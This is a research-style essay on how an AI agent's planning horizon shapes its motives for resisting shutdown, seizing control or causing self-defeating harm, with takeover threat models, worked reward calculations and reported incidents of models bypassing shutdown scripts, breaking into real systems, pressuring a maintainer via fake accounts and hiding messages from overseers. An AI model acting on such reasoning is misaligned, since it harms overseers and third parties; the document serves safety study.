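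Thornley calls an agent minimally patient if it sometimes accepts less at an earlier step to get more at a later one. His theorem shows that such an agent will sometimes achieve less now to prevent or cause a shutdown later, and that a more patient agent will give up more. To see why, suppose the agent would rather carry on as it is than be shut down before the later step. Because it is patient, there is a trade it prefers to carrying on, in which it loses something now and gains more later. It must therefore also prefer that trade to being shut down, despite the loss now. The same reasoning shows that an agent that would rather shut down than carry on will give something up now to cause the shutdown.

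The theorem assumes that the agent can rank any two outcomes, that its rankings are consistent and do not depend on which other options are available, and that it cares only about when shutdown occurs and what it achieves at each step.

In Thornley's example, the agent prefers discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first, so it will give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. An agent with discount factor γ would give up at most 101γ facts: about 91 at γ = 0.9, about 10 at γ = 0.1 and none at γ = 0.

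This supports the premise that impatience weakens the motive for seeking control, but Thornley presents it as bad news, because an agent also needs patience to be useful. An agent without even minimal patience would maximise what it achieves with its next action and ignore everything after that. Thornley expects such an agent to appear to be "flailing wildly", which would make it unsuitable for work such as running a data centre.

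An agent with a cut-off at the end of its episode avoids that problem, since it can give equal weight to all reward within a one-hour episode and no weight to anything afterwards. But the theorem still applies in full within that hour. If the agent expects somebody to press the button after ten minutes, it has an incentive to prevent this, because it would lose the remaining fifty minutes of reward.

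An experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad discusses, shows that an agent may resist shutdown even when it has little future to protect. Thirteen models worked through a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, they received a message saying that requesting the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, bypassed the shutdown and continued in 88 to 95% of attempts. Telling them to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by giving clearer instructions.

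All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and nothing harmful depended on whether they kept running, so the result is weak evidence about catastrophe. But it does show that a model can resist shutdown when the only obvious thing at stake is finishing a list of problems. Control is useful to a short-sighted agent too, though such an agent needs less control and for less time.

### Too few actions

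Suppose no AI could take over for at least six months. Carlsmith points out that a reward-seeker whose episode is shorter than that has no reason to attempt a takeover or help with one. If it learned that other AIs were planning one, it would report the plan to people as long as that earned it more reward. A schemer, by contrast, could start preparing at once, for example by hiding flaws in its developer's security software for a later model to exploit.

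This argument becomes stronger as the span an agent cares about gets shorter. An agent that wants only a high return for its current action would have to take over with a single action, which Mallen considers nearly impossible.

Longer episodes weaken this argument. An agent that takes 100 actions an hour takes 72,000 in a month, enough for a long and complicated plan. According to Mallen's January essay for Redwood Research, an agent that is rewarded after building one training environment is unlikely to disempower humanity first, but an agent that treats its whole deployment as one episode might well find that a takeover is the best way to get a high reward.

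Developers could unintentionally train a model to treat its whole deployment as a single task, with all its actions serving the same end. Mallen's May essay for Redwood Research considers companies that keep training a model while it works for them. They might reward each action according to its estimated contribution to the success of the whole deployment. Mallen is unsure how this would work in practice, because nobody has a collection of complete deployments from which to learn such estimates.

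The number of actions a takeover requires also depends on how much control people have already handed over. An agent that already runs the computers of a power company, a bank and an army has much less to do than one that has to break into them. Mallen describes how earlier models might weaken their developers' position by producing research that looks better than it is. Eventually, the developers might understand so little of their own project that a later model could take control just by steering it. The earlier models would not have to plan for this or care about it. A takeover that would once have taken a year could then be possible within an hour.

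A reward-seeker may also have a more limited goal, which is to control whatever determines its reward. It might need to control only one company's servers, and only until its score is safe. Taking over those servers requires fewer actions than disempowering humanity. It would probably also do less harm, unless people tried to take the servers back and the agent could stop them.

### Cooperation among selfish instances

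Copies of a schemer may all want the same long-term result, so one copy can do work that benefits another. Copies of a reward-seeker have different goals, because each wants reward for its own episode. Mallen gives the example of a reward-seeker that secretly starts an unmonitored copy of itself. The new copy believes that nobody will train it on what it does, so it has no clear reason to help the copy that started it. A capable agent might find a way around this problem, but a schemer would not face it.

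Selfish agents can still cooperate if they can trade. For example, some instances could help others seize the system that assigns rewards, in return for a promise of the maximum reward. But once the others control the system, they have no reason to keep that promise.

Philosophers call this structure Parfit's hitchhiker, after Derek Parfit. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and is willing to take him to town if he will pay on arrival. The man has no money with him, and the driver is very good at judging whether people will keep their word. Once they reach town, the man has already had his lift, so paying gains him nothing. If he follows causal decision theory, he will not pay. The driver foresees this and leaves him in the desert, although both would have been better off with the deal.

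The potential helpers are in the same position as the driver. If they expect the winners to keep everything, they will do their own tasks instead of helping. Mallen writes that reinforcement learning should, in theory, favour agents that do not repay help, just as the simplest training favours defection in the daily game described earlier.

The weakness of this argument is that the hitchhiker has to part with money, while the winners only have to change some numbers. Suppose giving a helper the maximum reward reduces a winner's own reward by one millionth. The winner will still do it if it cares about the helper's reward even a hundred-thousandth as much as its own. A general habit of accepting bargains that require almost no sacrifice would have the same effect. Mallen therefore thinks the hitchhiker problem offers little reassurance.

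Even a reliable promise of reward is worth nothing if the takeover fails. Suppose an instance can get a reward of 0.8 by doing its own task, while helping with the takeover would get it 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. Even if it fully trusts the promise, it will help only if it thinks the attempt has more than an 80% chance of success. An instance whose task is going badly and that expects only 0.1 would help at anything above 10%, so the first recruits would probably be the instances that were about to fail at their own tasks.

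There is also a free-rider problem. Suppose each of 100 instances can raise the chance of a successful takeover by half a percentage point by giving up 0.05 of the reward from its own task. A success brings every instance an extra reward of 1, whether or not it helped. Joining adds only 0.005 to an instance's own expected reward and loses it 0.05, so it doesn't join. Every instance reasons the same way, so none of them joins, even though each would gain 0.45 on average if they all did.

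The winners could solve this by rewarding only the instances that joined. Under that rule, an instance that expects the other 99 to join gains 0.45 by joining and nothing by holding back. But if it expects nobody else to join, it still loses by joining, so each instance needs some reason to expect the others to join.

The winners would also have to work out which instances had contributed, and Mallen thinks they might do this badly enough for some of the problem to remain. In this example, though, they could make many mistakes and an instance would still have reason to join. If they reward 90% of the instances that helped and mistakenly reward 60% of those that did not, and all the others join, an instance expects about 0.40 from joining and 0.30 from holding back.

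Near-identical instances might join without being offered anything in return. If they reasoned superrationally, like the agents in the button environment, each would compare a world where all 100 join with one where none do, and would decide to join. However, training seems to discourage such reasoning.

Selfishness is an obstacle to a takeover by many short-sighted AI instances, but a fragile one. It is strongest when the instances cannot communicate and think they are unlikely to succeed. More capable instances would probably communicate more easily and be more confident of success, so selfishness would hold them back less.

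### Agents that are cheap to satisfy

An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, forever and everywhere, could always use more of the world's resources. Carlsmith contrasts it with an agent that wants to make between three and five paperclips before 5 p.m. The second agent can get more than 99% of what it wants without harming anyone. A reward-seeker may be even easier to satisfy, because its developers can give it the highest possible score using almost no resources.

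The more an AI expects to get by cooperating, the less reason it has to gamble on a takeover. Suppose a reward-seeker expects 95% of the maximum reward if it cooperates, all of it if it takes over, and none if it tries and fails. It should try only if its chance of success is above 95%. A schemer that expects to achieve only 1% of its aims under human control should try at any chance above 1%, so many plans would be worth trying for the schemer but not for the reward-seeker.

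If developers can satisfy an agent with small rewards, others can use small rewards to win its help. Mallen's May essay for Redwood Research describes how a person or another AI could promise the agent reward in return for help against its developers. Even if most instances care only about their own scores, a single instance with larger plans could recruit them. Its promise would be credible as long as it seemed likely to win, since keeping the promise would take so few of its resources.

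The buyer might not need to contact the agent. Mallen thinks whoever ends up in power will probably spend something on rewarding AIs that helped. An agent might work this out for itself and act on behalf of a future ruler who had never made it an offer.

A short horizon limits this kind of bribery. An agent that cares only about the next hour can't be bribed with a reward that arrives after that hour, unless it also cares about later changes to its recorded score. If developers already give the agent the maximum reward and it wants no more than that, a briber can only offer to deliver that reward more reliably.

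The desire for reliability could also lead an agent to take over without being bribed. Even an agent with a modest goal can want more certainty. Carlsmith mentions one that wants to solve a mathematics problem correctly and uses enormous amounts of computing power to check its answer repeatedly. A reward-seeker might similarly worry that people will change their minds about its score, run out of money or lose control of the company. Mallen uses the term "outcome enforcement" for the danger that such an agent takes control because it trusts itself to deliver the reward more than it trusts people, even if they are willing to provide it.

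The risk grows the longer the agent has to trust people. Suppose it thinks people are 99.9% likely to keep their side of the arrangement on any given day. If its episode lasts one day, it does better by force only if a takeover is more than 99.9% likely to succeed. If the episode lasts 100 days and a single breach would lose it the reward, the chance that people keep their side throughout is only about 90%, so a takeover needs only a little more than a 90% chance of success to be the better option.

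These calculations assume that the agent cares only about reward, so that if its attempt failed, it would mind losing its present reward but not what its developers did to it later. An agent with even slight concern for people would be unlikely to overthrow them for a few percentage points of extra certainty. Mallen partly shares the doubt that such an unambitious goal would lead an agent to take over the world. But he thinks that AIs that still want reward once they can easily take over will probably do so, especially if people seem unpredictable and power is already changing hands.

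### Longer tasks and greater capability

The argument that a short-sighted agent can take too few actions to cause large-scale harm weakens faster than the others as tasks get longer and agents become more capable. Longer tasks give an agent more time, and a more capable agent achieves more in each hour. People also tend to give capable agents more authority, so a takeover would take fewer steps.

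Power is still useful mainly for later purposes as tasks lengthen, but this offers less protection because the agent can do more with power before its episode ends. Greater capability alone does little to weaken the protection. An agent with an hour-long horizon, however capable, still has no use for control that takes two hours to produce any benefit.

Longer tasks also reduce the need for selfish instances to bargain with one another. If many helpers work for a month toward a single shared reward, an agent that wants reward on the episode no longer has to bargain with them, because they all want the same thing. Agents that want only a high return for their own current action would still have to bargain if developers rewarded each action separately. When instances do have separate goals, more capable ones can more easily predict one another and agree on terms.

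Of the reasons a short-sighted agent might not attempt a takeover, being easy to satisfy should last longest as its tasks get longer. People can give a high score as easily after a month as after an hour, and an agent that expects to receive one will reject most gambles. But this depends on a takeover being riskier than trusting people. A more capable agent is more likely to succeed at a takeover, and a longer task gives people more opportunities to let the agent down. An agent that spends an hour fixing a bug, with no access to anything important, has little chance of taking over and little reason to try. If the same agent ran a data centre for a year, its restraint might depend almost entirely on how much it trusted its owners.

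## Why a short horizon may remove restraint

An agent that distrusts its owners may still need them. If it expects to want electricity and new chips next year, it has a reason to protect the people who provide them, even if it cares little about those people. An agent that gives no weight to next year lacks that reason, so although a short horizon makes power less useful to it, it also has less reason to avoid causing destruction.

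### Suicide for the AI

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everybody dropping dead at once. AI Impacts replies that making the other side lose is not the same as winning. If everybody dropped dead today, the power stations would soon stop, and so would the AI. The argument has five steps:

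1. The AI has goals that it wants to pursue for a long time.
2. To pursue them it must keep running, which takes electricity, spare parts and new chips.
3. People provide all of these, and much of what they know is unwritten.
4. The AI cannot be confident of replacing those people until it has tried every part of their work.
5. Killing everyone before then would risk the AI's whole future, so it would do better to wait.

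Most of the objections concern the fourth step. A very capable AI might expect to work out chipmaking for itself, but AI Impacts answers that its future would then depend on skills it had never used. Robots with hands as good as ours would reduce the risk a lot, but running a chip plant also takes skills that most people lack. If the AI practised first, people would probably notice, because a chip plant is much harder to hide than an aim. The AI might persuade or force the right workers to help, but there are many of them and they are spread across the world.

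The claim that people would notice seems weaker than the rest. Practice looks suspicious only if nobody asked for it, and Cotra expects developers to teach AI systems the work of chip plants because it would be profitable. AI Impacts considers that people might ask an AI to prove it could rebuild its own supply chain, and calls this an obviously dangerous request. But the request could come in parts, with separate companies automating the mines, the grid and the chip plants for ordinary commercial reasons.

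A commenter on the essay agrees that an AI would need people for more than zero days after moving against them, and is interested in how many more. But the commenter complains that AI Impacts never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side, and so misses "obvious partial mitigations". These might include running on a small share of the world's chips and keeping the rest as spares, or leaving the workers it needs alive. Such workarounds would let an AI act sooner, but the spare chips would eventually run out, and an AI that left the workers alive would not have killed everyone.

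AI Impacts is not sure that an advanced AI would have long-term goals, and grants that the argument would be irrelevant to one without them. It adds that such an AI would also have less use for control over resources, which removes much of the reason to expect it to kill everyone. The remaining concern is agents that want destruction for its own sake, which AI Impacts compares to people who commit murder-suicide. It thinks these agents are still a problem, but a smaller one than killers who seek power.

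An agent's dependence on people restrains it only if losing their help would affect it within its planning horizon. An agent with a one-hour horizon needs only an hour of electricity. If the data centre's backup generators will run for a day, the agent could black out the country and still finish its task. Even a strong desire to keep running until then would give it a selfish reason to avoid only the damage that would reach its own machines within the hour.

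### Motives that survive

The concession about motive covers anything an AI might do to gain power for later use. An agent may have other reasons to cause harm, and at least four of them apply even within a short episode.

In the May essay for Redwood Research, Mallen expects that a short-sighted reward-seeker might brazenly try to rescue an episode that is going badly. If the data-centre agent reaches eleven o'clock with half the computation still to do, it expects no reward from carrying on normally. Almost anything that might work then looks better, including steps it would have rejected at noon.

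A second motive is to avoid a bad score. An agent that has cheated may want to stop anyone from finding out before the grade is final. Mallen thinks such cover-ups can grow, because an AI that hides one problem may then have to hide the cover-up too, and each time it has more to lose from exposure. A third motive is to seize the reward itself, which a short-sighted agent has to hold only until the episode ends.

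In all three cases, the agent gains nothing from causing greater harm. It would cause a disaster only if the easiest way to get its reward happened to involve one, as with the electricity trader. So far the harm has mostly been small. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes an Australian who asked an AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class. The assistant found a flaw in the booking system and cancelled a stranger's place. Axios finds the same pattern in dozens of breaches in 2026, where people set the objective and the agents improvised harmful ways to reach it.

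The fourth motive is to complete a destructive assignment. A person who wanted to wreck a country's grid could give the job to an agent that expects its reward when the grid fails. The agent would not need a use for power or a grievance. An agent with long-term goals has a selfish reason to refuse, at least if the damage would spread to its own data centres, but one whose goals end with the assignment does not. It might still refuse because it cares about people or because its developers trained it to. Losing the selfish restraint seems to matter most for this motive, because somebody intends the damage to be large.

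### Acting at once

Mallen gives two reasons to expect people to notice misbehaviour by short-sighted agents. Most such agents can't wait until humans have put them in charge, because the present task is their only chance to get what they want. They also may not care whether somebody catches them afterwards.

A short horizon encourages rash attempts. If an attempt to seize the scoring system has a 5% chance of success today but would have a 60% chance next year, a schemer that expects to be around next year waits. A reward-seeker that is about to fail its task, and expects only 1% of the maximum reward if it behaves, tries today because next year's better odds are no use to it.

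The agent still has reason to avoid detection that comes early enough to stop it or lower its score. If developers regularly audit old work and revise the rewards, training may teach it to avoid later discovery too. An influence-seeker has reason to hide its misbehaviour from the start, since discovery could end its deployment. Mallen thinks it might even hide misbehaviour by other copies, in case discovery leads the developers to retire the whole model.

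Early, clumsy attempts would be useful warnings, but Mallen doubts that developers would necessarily heed them, because each incident might look too minor to justify a pause, and models already show signs of this kind of motive. A more basic limitation is that seeing one attempt only helps people prevent later ones. This is very useful when an agent cancels a fitness booking, but not when its first attempt takes down the grid.

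### Survival pressure

An agent that is about to fail has little left to lose. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, work out what follows when such an agent is otherwise perfectly rational. Their agent has a budget b, to which it adds every reward and from which it subtracts every loss. When the budget reaches zero, the agent stops for good. It therefore can't lose more than it has, and a reward R counts for it as

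max(−b, R)

With a budget of 10, a loss of 100 costs the agent 10. Economists call this limited liability, and it is why the owners of a nearly bankrupt company may favour a wild gamble. The agent's total value is

V(b) = average of max(−b, R) + Σ P(b′) × V(b′)

The sum runs over every positive budget b′ the agent might have at the next step, each weighted by its probability P(b′). The first term makes gambling more attractive because it leaves out part of the losses, while the second makes it less attractive because an agent that stops gets nothing more. With a short horizon, the agent has little future to lose, so the first term dominates.

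The authors' main example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. If that falls to zero, the user ends the conversation. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give a very detailed one:

| Choice | Possible rewards | True average | Average for the assistant at a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | Always 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
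| Very detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best on average. But if one round remains and the budget is 10, the assistant gives the very detailed answer, because it loses 10 from either kind of failure and the detailed answer fails less often. The user bears the rest of the −100 loss.

With the same low budget but a long conversation ahead, the assistant becomes overcautious and asks for more detail, because it has many future rewards to protect. Jarne Ornia and colleagues calculate that it stops choosing the risky answer at a horizon somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. With a large enough budget, it chooses the moderate answer. The researchers also prove general versions of these results, showing that scarce resources make an agent reckless near the end of its horizon and timid when the end is far away.

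They also show why threats don't work. An assistant with a budget of 10 loses 10 whether the worst penalty is −100 or −1,000. The designer has to raise the reward for a safe alternative instead. With one round left, asking for more detail would have to be worth more than 9. Raising the reward works only if some available action can't lead to the bad outcome.

Self-defeating harm is an extreme case of limited liability. The harm to people is enormous, but the most the agent can lose is the reward it still expects, which is almost nothing for a short-sighted agent on a failing task. The model is very simple, though. It has one kind of resource, and the agent knows all the probabilities and cares only about its reward. An agent with even modest concern for the user would give some weight to the missing 90.

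Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave five models a small gambling problem. The player starts with $1. A safe coin always pays $1, while a risky one wins or loses $10 with equal probability, and the game ends if the money runs out. In a three-round game, starting with the risky coin leaves the player with about $6.88 on average, and starting with the safe one leaves $6.50, if the player makes the best choices afterwards. In a ten-round game, playing only the safe coin leaves the player with $11, while starting with the risky coin leaves $10 on average.

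All five models chose the safe coin at the start of the ten-round game. In the three-round game, the three models that reason at length before answering (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the gamble when they had time to think, but chose the safe coin when the researchers told them to think as little as possible. The other two models, which don't reason this way, also chose the safe coin. One of them, GPT-4o, counted the full $10 loss as though the player would have to pay it.

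The researchers present this as an illustration rather than an experiment, and the models are old. The prompt also told the models to maximise their expected return, so the result reflects their ability to spot the loophole, not their own willingness to take risks. But the better reasoners gambled because they saw that somebody else would bear part of the loss, which suggests that greater capability will not necessarily make an agent more careful.

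### Choices about money

The waiting argument requires an AI to care about its future at least as far ahead as the end of its dependence on people, which may be years away. Taken at face value, tests of current models' patience suggest that they do. At the discount rates that Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured, an outcome five years away keeps at least a tenth of its value for the models, compared with about 4% for people. A model that really decided this way would have a lot to lose in a catastrophe that also destroyed it.

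There is little reason to trust the numbers as they stand. Most of the models in *Sparks of Rationality* showed no consistent pattern of discounting, and *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* quotes a model's explanation that it was imitating human impatience.

These tests also leave out what matters most for catastrophe. Both options are gains, and taking the sooner one harms nobody and does not stop the model from running. Rios-Sialer and colleagues note that such choices are useful because they separate preference from effort, attention and planning. An agent twenty hours into a difficult job has to deal with all of these at once, and may behave quite differently from one answering a question about money.

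### Four incidents in cybersecurity tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company. The testers told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Each run lasted 10 to 34 hours, and the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic builds into its public products.

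In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all probably run by security companies that check new software. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a real company's database. Throughout, it wrote that the internet it was using was simulated.

The model appeared not to believe that its target was real, though it had good evidence and was capable of interpreting it. When Anthropic showed each piece of evidence to separate copies of Mythos 5, they judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so for only 1% of them. Anthropic also replayed the moment when the model was settling on its plan, adding stronger signs that the system was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%,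 but it went ahead in roughly 45% of replays with or without the new evidence.

This behavior probably reflects a disbelief that the target was real, which suited the task, rather than indifference. When Anthropic added a line stating that the system was on the public internet, the model never published the software by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do it. A model that did not care whether its target was real would have ignored that line. When Anthropic got the model to admit that it might be causing real harm and asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or reduced its activity 7% of the time.

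The model's restraint also faded quickly. A reminder to leave outside systems alone stopped it in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since then.

An unreleased research model broke into other organisations' systems after its task became impossible. The machine it was supposed to attack had shut down after 24 hours, so the model looked for the data elsewhere. It had tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. Later it recognised a company's name and stopped. This may have been luck, since it stopped within ten turns in only 5.5% of replays from that point.

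This model, too, mainly disbelieved the evidence, but its case also shows that the motive to save a failing task can be strong and that developers can sometimes remove it easily. In every replay where Anthropic gave the model a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, the model used it within four turns of losing its target.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. It had failed to foresee that it would harm people who had not agreed to the test, and it had not checked.

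Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. This fits an agent that doesn't mind being caught, but a model that thinks it is in a simulation would also have no reason to hide anything. Even so, Anthropic didn't discover one incident from January until August. It also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's claims about a simulation were persuasive. Its newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

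Agents at OpenAI behaved less like short-sighted individuals. According to Axios, they found a way to leave messages for later agents within the company's systems and used it to share passwords and strategies. Staff accidentally erased the messages while dealing with a server failure, and within two days the agents had set up a replacement. They eventually broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent that cared only about its own score would gain nothing by helping its successors, so self-interest may divide instances less than the theory suggests. But programmers also share notes, and the agents could have been imitating them without any plan for the future.

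### The replays at the UK AI Security Institute

Mythos 5 did something similar in July 2026 in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. Here the testers had deliberately given it internet access. The model tried to get harmful code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs.

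To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the attack without internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). During a long task, a model periodically replaces its full record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let one copy of the model continue for up to 50 turns and asked another whether an attack would do harm.

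With about four additions, the copies that answered questions usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the test. Even with all 16 additions, every copy that continued the task attacked. When the researchers then added a section to the summary stating plainly that the model should not attack, 3 of 25 copies still attacked.

Disbelief explains this less well than it explains the earlier incidents. The model could draw the right conclusion when asked, and other copies behaved no differently when it did so more reliably. This may be the closest these cases come to a model not caring. But the model may instead never have asked itself the question. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that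 the maintainer was an AI from a file of instructions for AI coding tools, though many human programmers keep such a file.

The instruction not to attack stopped 22 of the 25 copies, so what the testers wanted had some influence on Mythos 5. The placement of the added text may partly explain why these results differ from Anthropic's. Anthropic's decisive line was among the last things its model read before acting, while the additions in the AISI replays were part of a long summary. Knowledge that the model could state on request seems to have had little influence on its actions unless something brought it up at the right moment.

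Mythos 5 was the worst case but not the only one. Six of the seven models in the comparison, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between the models' answers and actions was clear in only three models, all of them Anthropic's. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, perhaps partly because it more often wrote that somebody might be testing its alignment.

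### The distance from self-defeating harm

None of these models had to choose between its task and its own future. The models may have been willing to harm other people, but breaking into a company's database or taking over a software project does not threaten the systems a model runs on or their power supply. Each run was also going to end anyway when its time was up.

A short horizon does not explain much of the behaviour either. The harm to the maintainer or the companies would have happened during the run or very soon after it, so even a model that ignored everything after the end of its task had a chance to take it into account. The models neglected harm to people outside the task. A far-sighted agent can neglect that harm just as easily, and would spare those people only if it expected to need them.

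To clearly show willingness, a model would have to understand that finishing its task would bring down the systems it depends on, believe that this would really happen, and finish anyway. Nobody can test this with a real power grid, and capable models increasingly recognise simulated ones. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it was too aware of being in a simulation for them to trust the results. They still recommend treating bad behaviour in simulations as important evidence, partly because some models write that they are in a simulation when they are in real use.

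That habit could lead an agent to cause self-defeating harm without being willing to. The agent might wreck a real power grid while insisting that the grid was part of an exercise, as Mythos 5 did about the internet. A longer horizon would not restrain such an agent, because the agent would not expect the collapse of a simulated grid to threaten its future.

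## A worked model of patience and self-destruction

An agent that believes the grid is real still has to weigh what it could gain before a collapse against what it would lose afterwards. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how this trade-off depends on the agent's horizon.

Suppose an agent can either cooperate with people and earn a reward of 1 at every step, or commit to a drastic act, such as seizing a country's power stations for its own use. Preparing the act takes five steps, during which the agent earns nothing. It then earns 3 per step for ten steps, until the infrastructure fails because nobody is maintaining it. After that it earns nothing. The agent knows all this, cares only about its own total reward, and has to choose now.

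### The dangerous middle range

If the agent counts the next T steps equally and ignores everything later, its totals are:

| T | Cooperate | Drastic act | Drastic act by a self-sufficient AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 15 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| 29 | 29 | 30 | 72 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 75 |
| 100 | 100 | 30 | 285 |

An agent that looks ahead 7 steps or fewer cooperates, because the act would not make up for its preparation within that time. With a horizon of 8 to 29 steps, it prefers the act. At 30 steps it is indifferent, and beyond that it cooperates again because the act would lose it too much future reward. Lengthening its horizon from 5 steps to 15 therefore makes it dangerous, and lengthening it further to 50 makes it safe again.

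A self-sufficient AI keeps earning 3 per step after the act because nothing it needs collapses, so it prefers the act whenever its horizon is 8 steps or longer. An agent with a long horizon therefore avoids the act only while the agent depends on people.

The act might also fail. Suppose it succeeds with probability p, and failure pays nothing. Write r for the reward per step from cooperating, R for the reward per step after a successful act, d for the steps of preparation and k for the steps until the collapse. As long as some horizon favours the act, the dangerous range is

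pRd/(pR − r) < T < pRk/r

The left side is where the act overtakes cooperation, and the right side is where cooperation catches up. At p = 0.7 these are about 9.5 and 21, so the range of horizons that favour the act shrinks to from 10 to 20 steps. At p = 0.5 both are 15, and no horizon favours the act.

The act's lead is greatest just as the infrastructure fails, after d + k steps. If it isn't ahead by then, it never will be. A dangerous range therefore exists only if

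pRk > (d + k)r

Developers could eliminate the range by raising r. If the act is certain to succeed, a reward of 1.5 per step for cooperation narrows the range to between 11 and 19 steps, and a reward of 2 eliminates it. Raising r would be easy if the agent wanted only a high score. But a self-sufficient agent that received 2 per step would still prefer the act at 16 steps or more, and only a reward of 3 would remove its motive completely.

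A slower collapse widens the range of horizons that favour the act. If the infrastructure lasted fifty steps instead of ten, the range would run from 8 to 149, while if it lasted only two, no horizon would favour the act. Spare chips and backup generators make a data centre more reliable, but they would also give an agent longer to benefit from what it had seized.

The lower limit exists only because the act requires preparation. This is how the model represents the argument that a short episode contains too few actions to cause a catastrophe. An agent that already runs the power stations might need no preparation (d = 0), in which case it would prefer the act at every horizon from 1 to 29 steps.

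### With discounting

An agent that discounts at γ per step values cooperation at r/(1 − γ). It values a drastic act that is certain to succeed at γᵈR(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), where γᵈ reflects the delay and 1 − γᵏ reflects the collapse. It therefore chooses the act when

γᵈR(1 − γᵏ) > r

With the original numbers, this holds for γ between about 0.83 and 0.94. Below that range, the preparation takes too long to be worthwhile, and above it, the future rewards lost in the collapse outweigh the gain from the act. Without a collapse, the condition is γᵈR > r, so every agent with γ above about 0.80 chooses the act.

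Discounting agents are harder to tempt than agents with a cut-off because they always give some weight to the collapse, whereas an agent that ignores everything after step 15 gives it none. Even at the most dangerous discount factor, about 0.90, the act is worth only 15% more than cooperation. A success chance below about 87% removes the temptation for every discounter, but the chance has to fall to 50% to remove it for every agent with a cut-off.

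### Acting later

So far the agent has had to choose between acting now and never acting. If it can also cooperate for a while and act later, its choice depends largely on whether its horizon moves forward as time passes. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) distinguishes an agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead from one that ignores everything after a fixed date.

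In the paper's example of a moving horizon, an agent looks two steps ahead and can collect a reward now or a slightly larger one at the next step. It waits, then faces the same choice at the next step and waits again, so it never collects anything.

The same thing happens here to an agent that always looks 20 steps ahead. Acting now would bring it 30, but cooperating for five steps and then acting would bring 35, so it waits. At the next step it has the same reason to wait again. With a moving horizon, only agents that look 8 to 15 steps ahead go through with the act.

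A fixed end date has a much worse effect. An agent with 1,000 steps left can cooperate for 985 and then begin the act, earning 1,015 instead of 1,000. The agent becomes dangerous when 15 steps remain, however long its episode is. Long horizons were safe in the table only because the agent could not delay the act.

An agent that wants reward on its current episode has a fixed time horizon, at least if it knows when the episode will end, while the horizon of an agent that has learned to care about the next 300 exchanges moves forward with each exchange. The two could behave identically for most of a long task, so good behaviour early on would be weak evidence of how an agent would act near the end.

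Discounting by a constant γ avoids both problems. If the act is better than cooperation, the agent does it at once, and if not, putting it off doesn't help. Lattimore and Hutter show that this is the only discounting rule based purely on delay that never makes an agent change its plans.

### The chance of replacement

Lattimore and Hutter also interpret γ as the discount factor of an agent that will die with probability 1 − γ at each step and does not care what happens afterwards. Replacement has the same effect on an agent that values only its own future rewards. If such an agent is otherwise perfectly patient but faces a 10% chance of replacement per step, it behaves as though its discount factor were 0.9.

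In the model, an agent that doesn't otherwise discount the future chooses the drastic act if its chance of being replaced is between about 6% and 17% per step. If the agent already discounts the future, a smaller chance can be enough. At γ = 0.97, an agent that is certain it won't be replaced cooperates, but a 5% chance of replacement per step lowers its effective discount factor to 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.92, and it chooses the drastic act.

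These figures assume that the risk of replacement continues after the act. But an agent that seizes the power stations may also stop its developers from replacing it. If the risk ends once the preparation is complete, the dangerous range widens to between about 4% and 39%.

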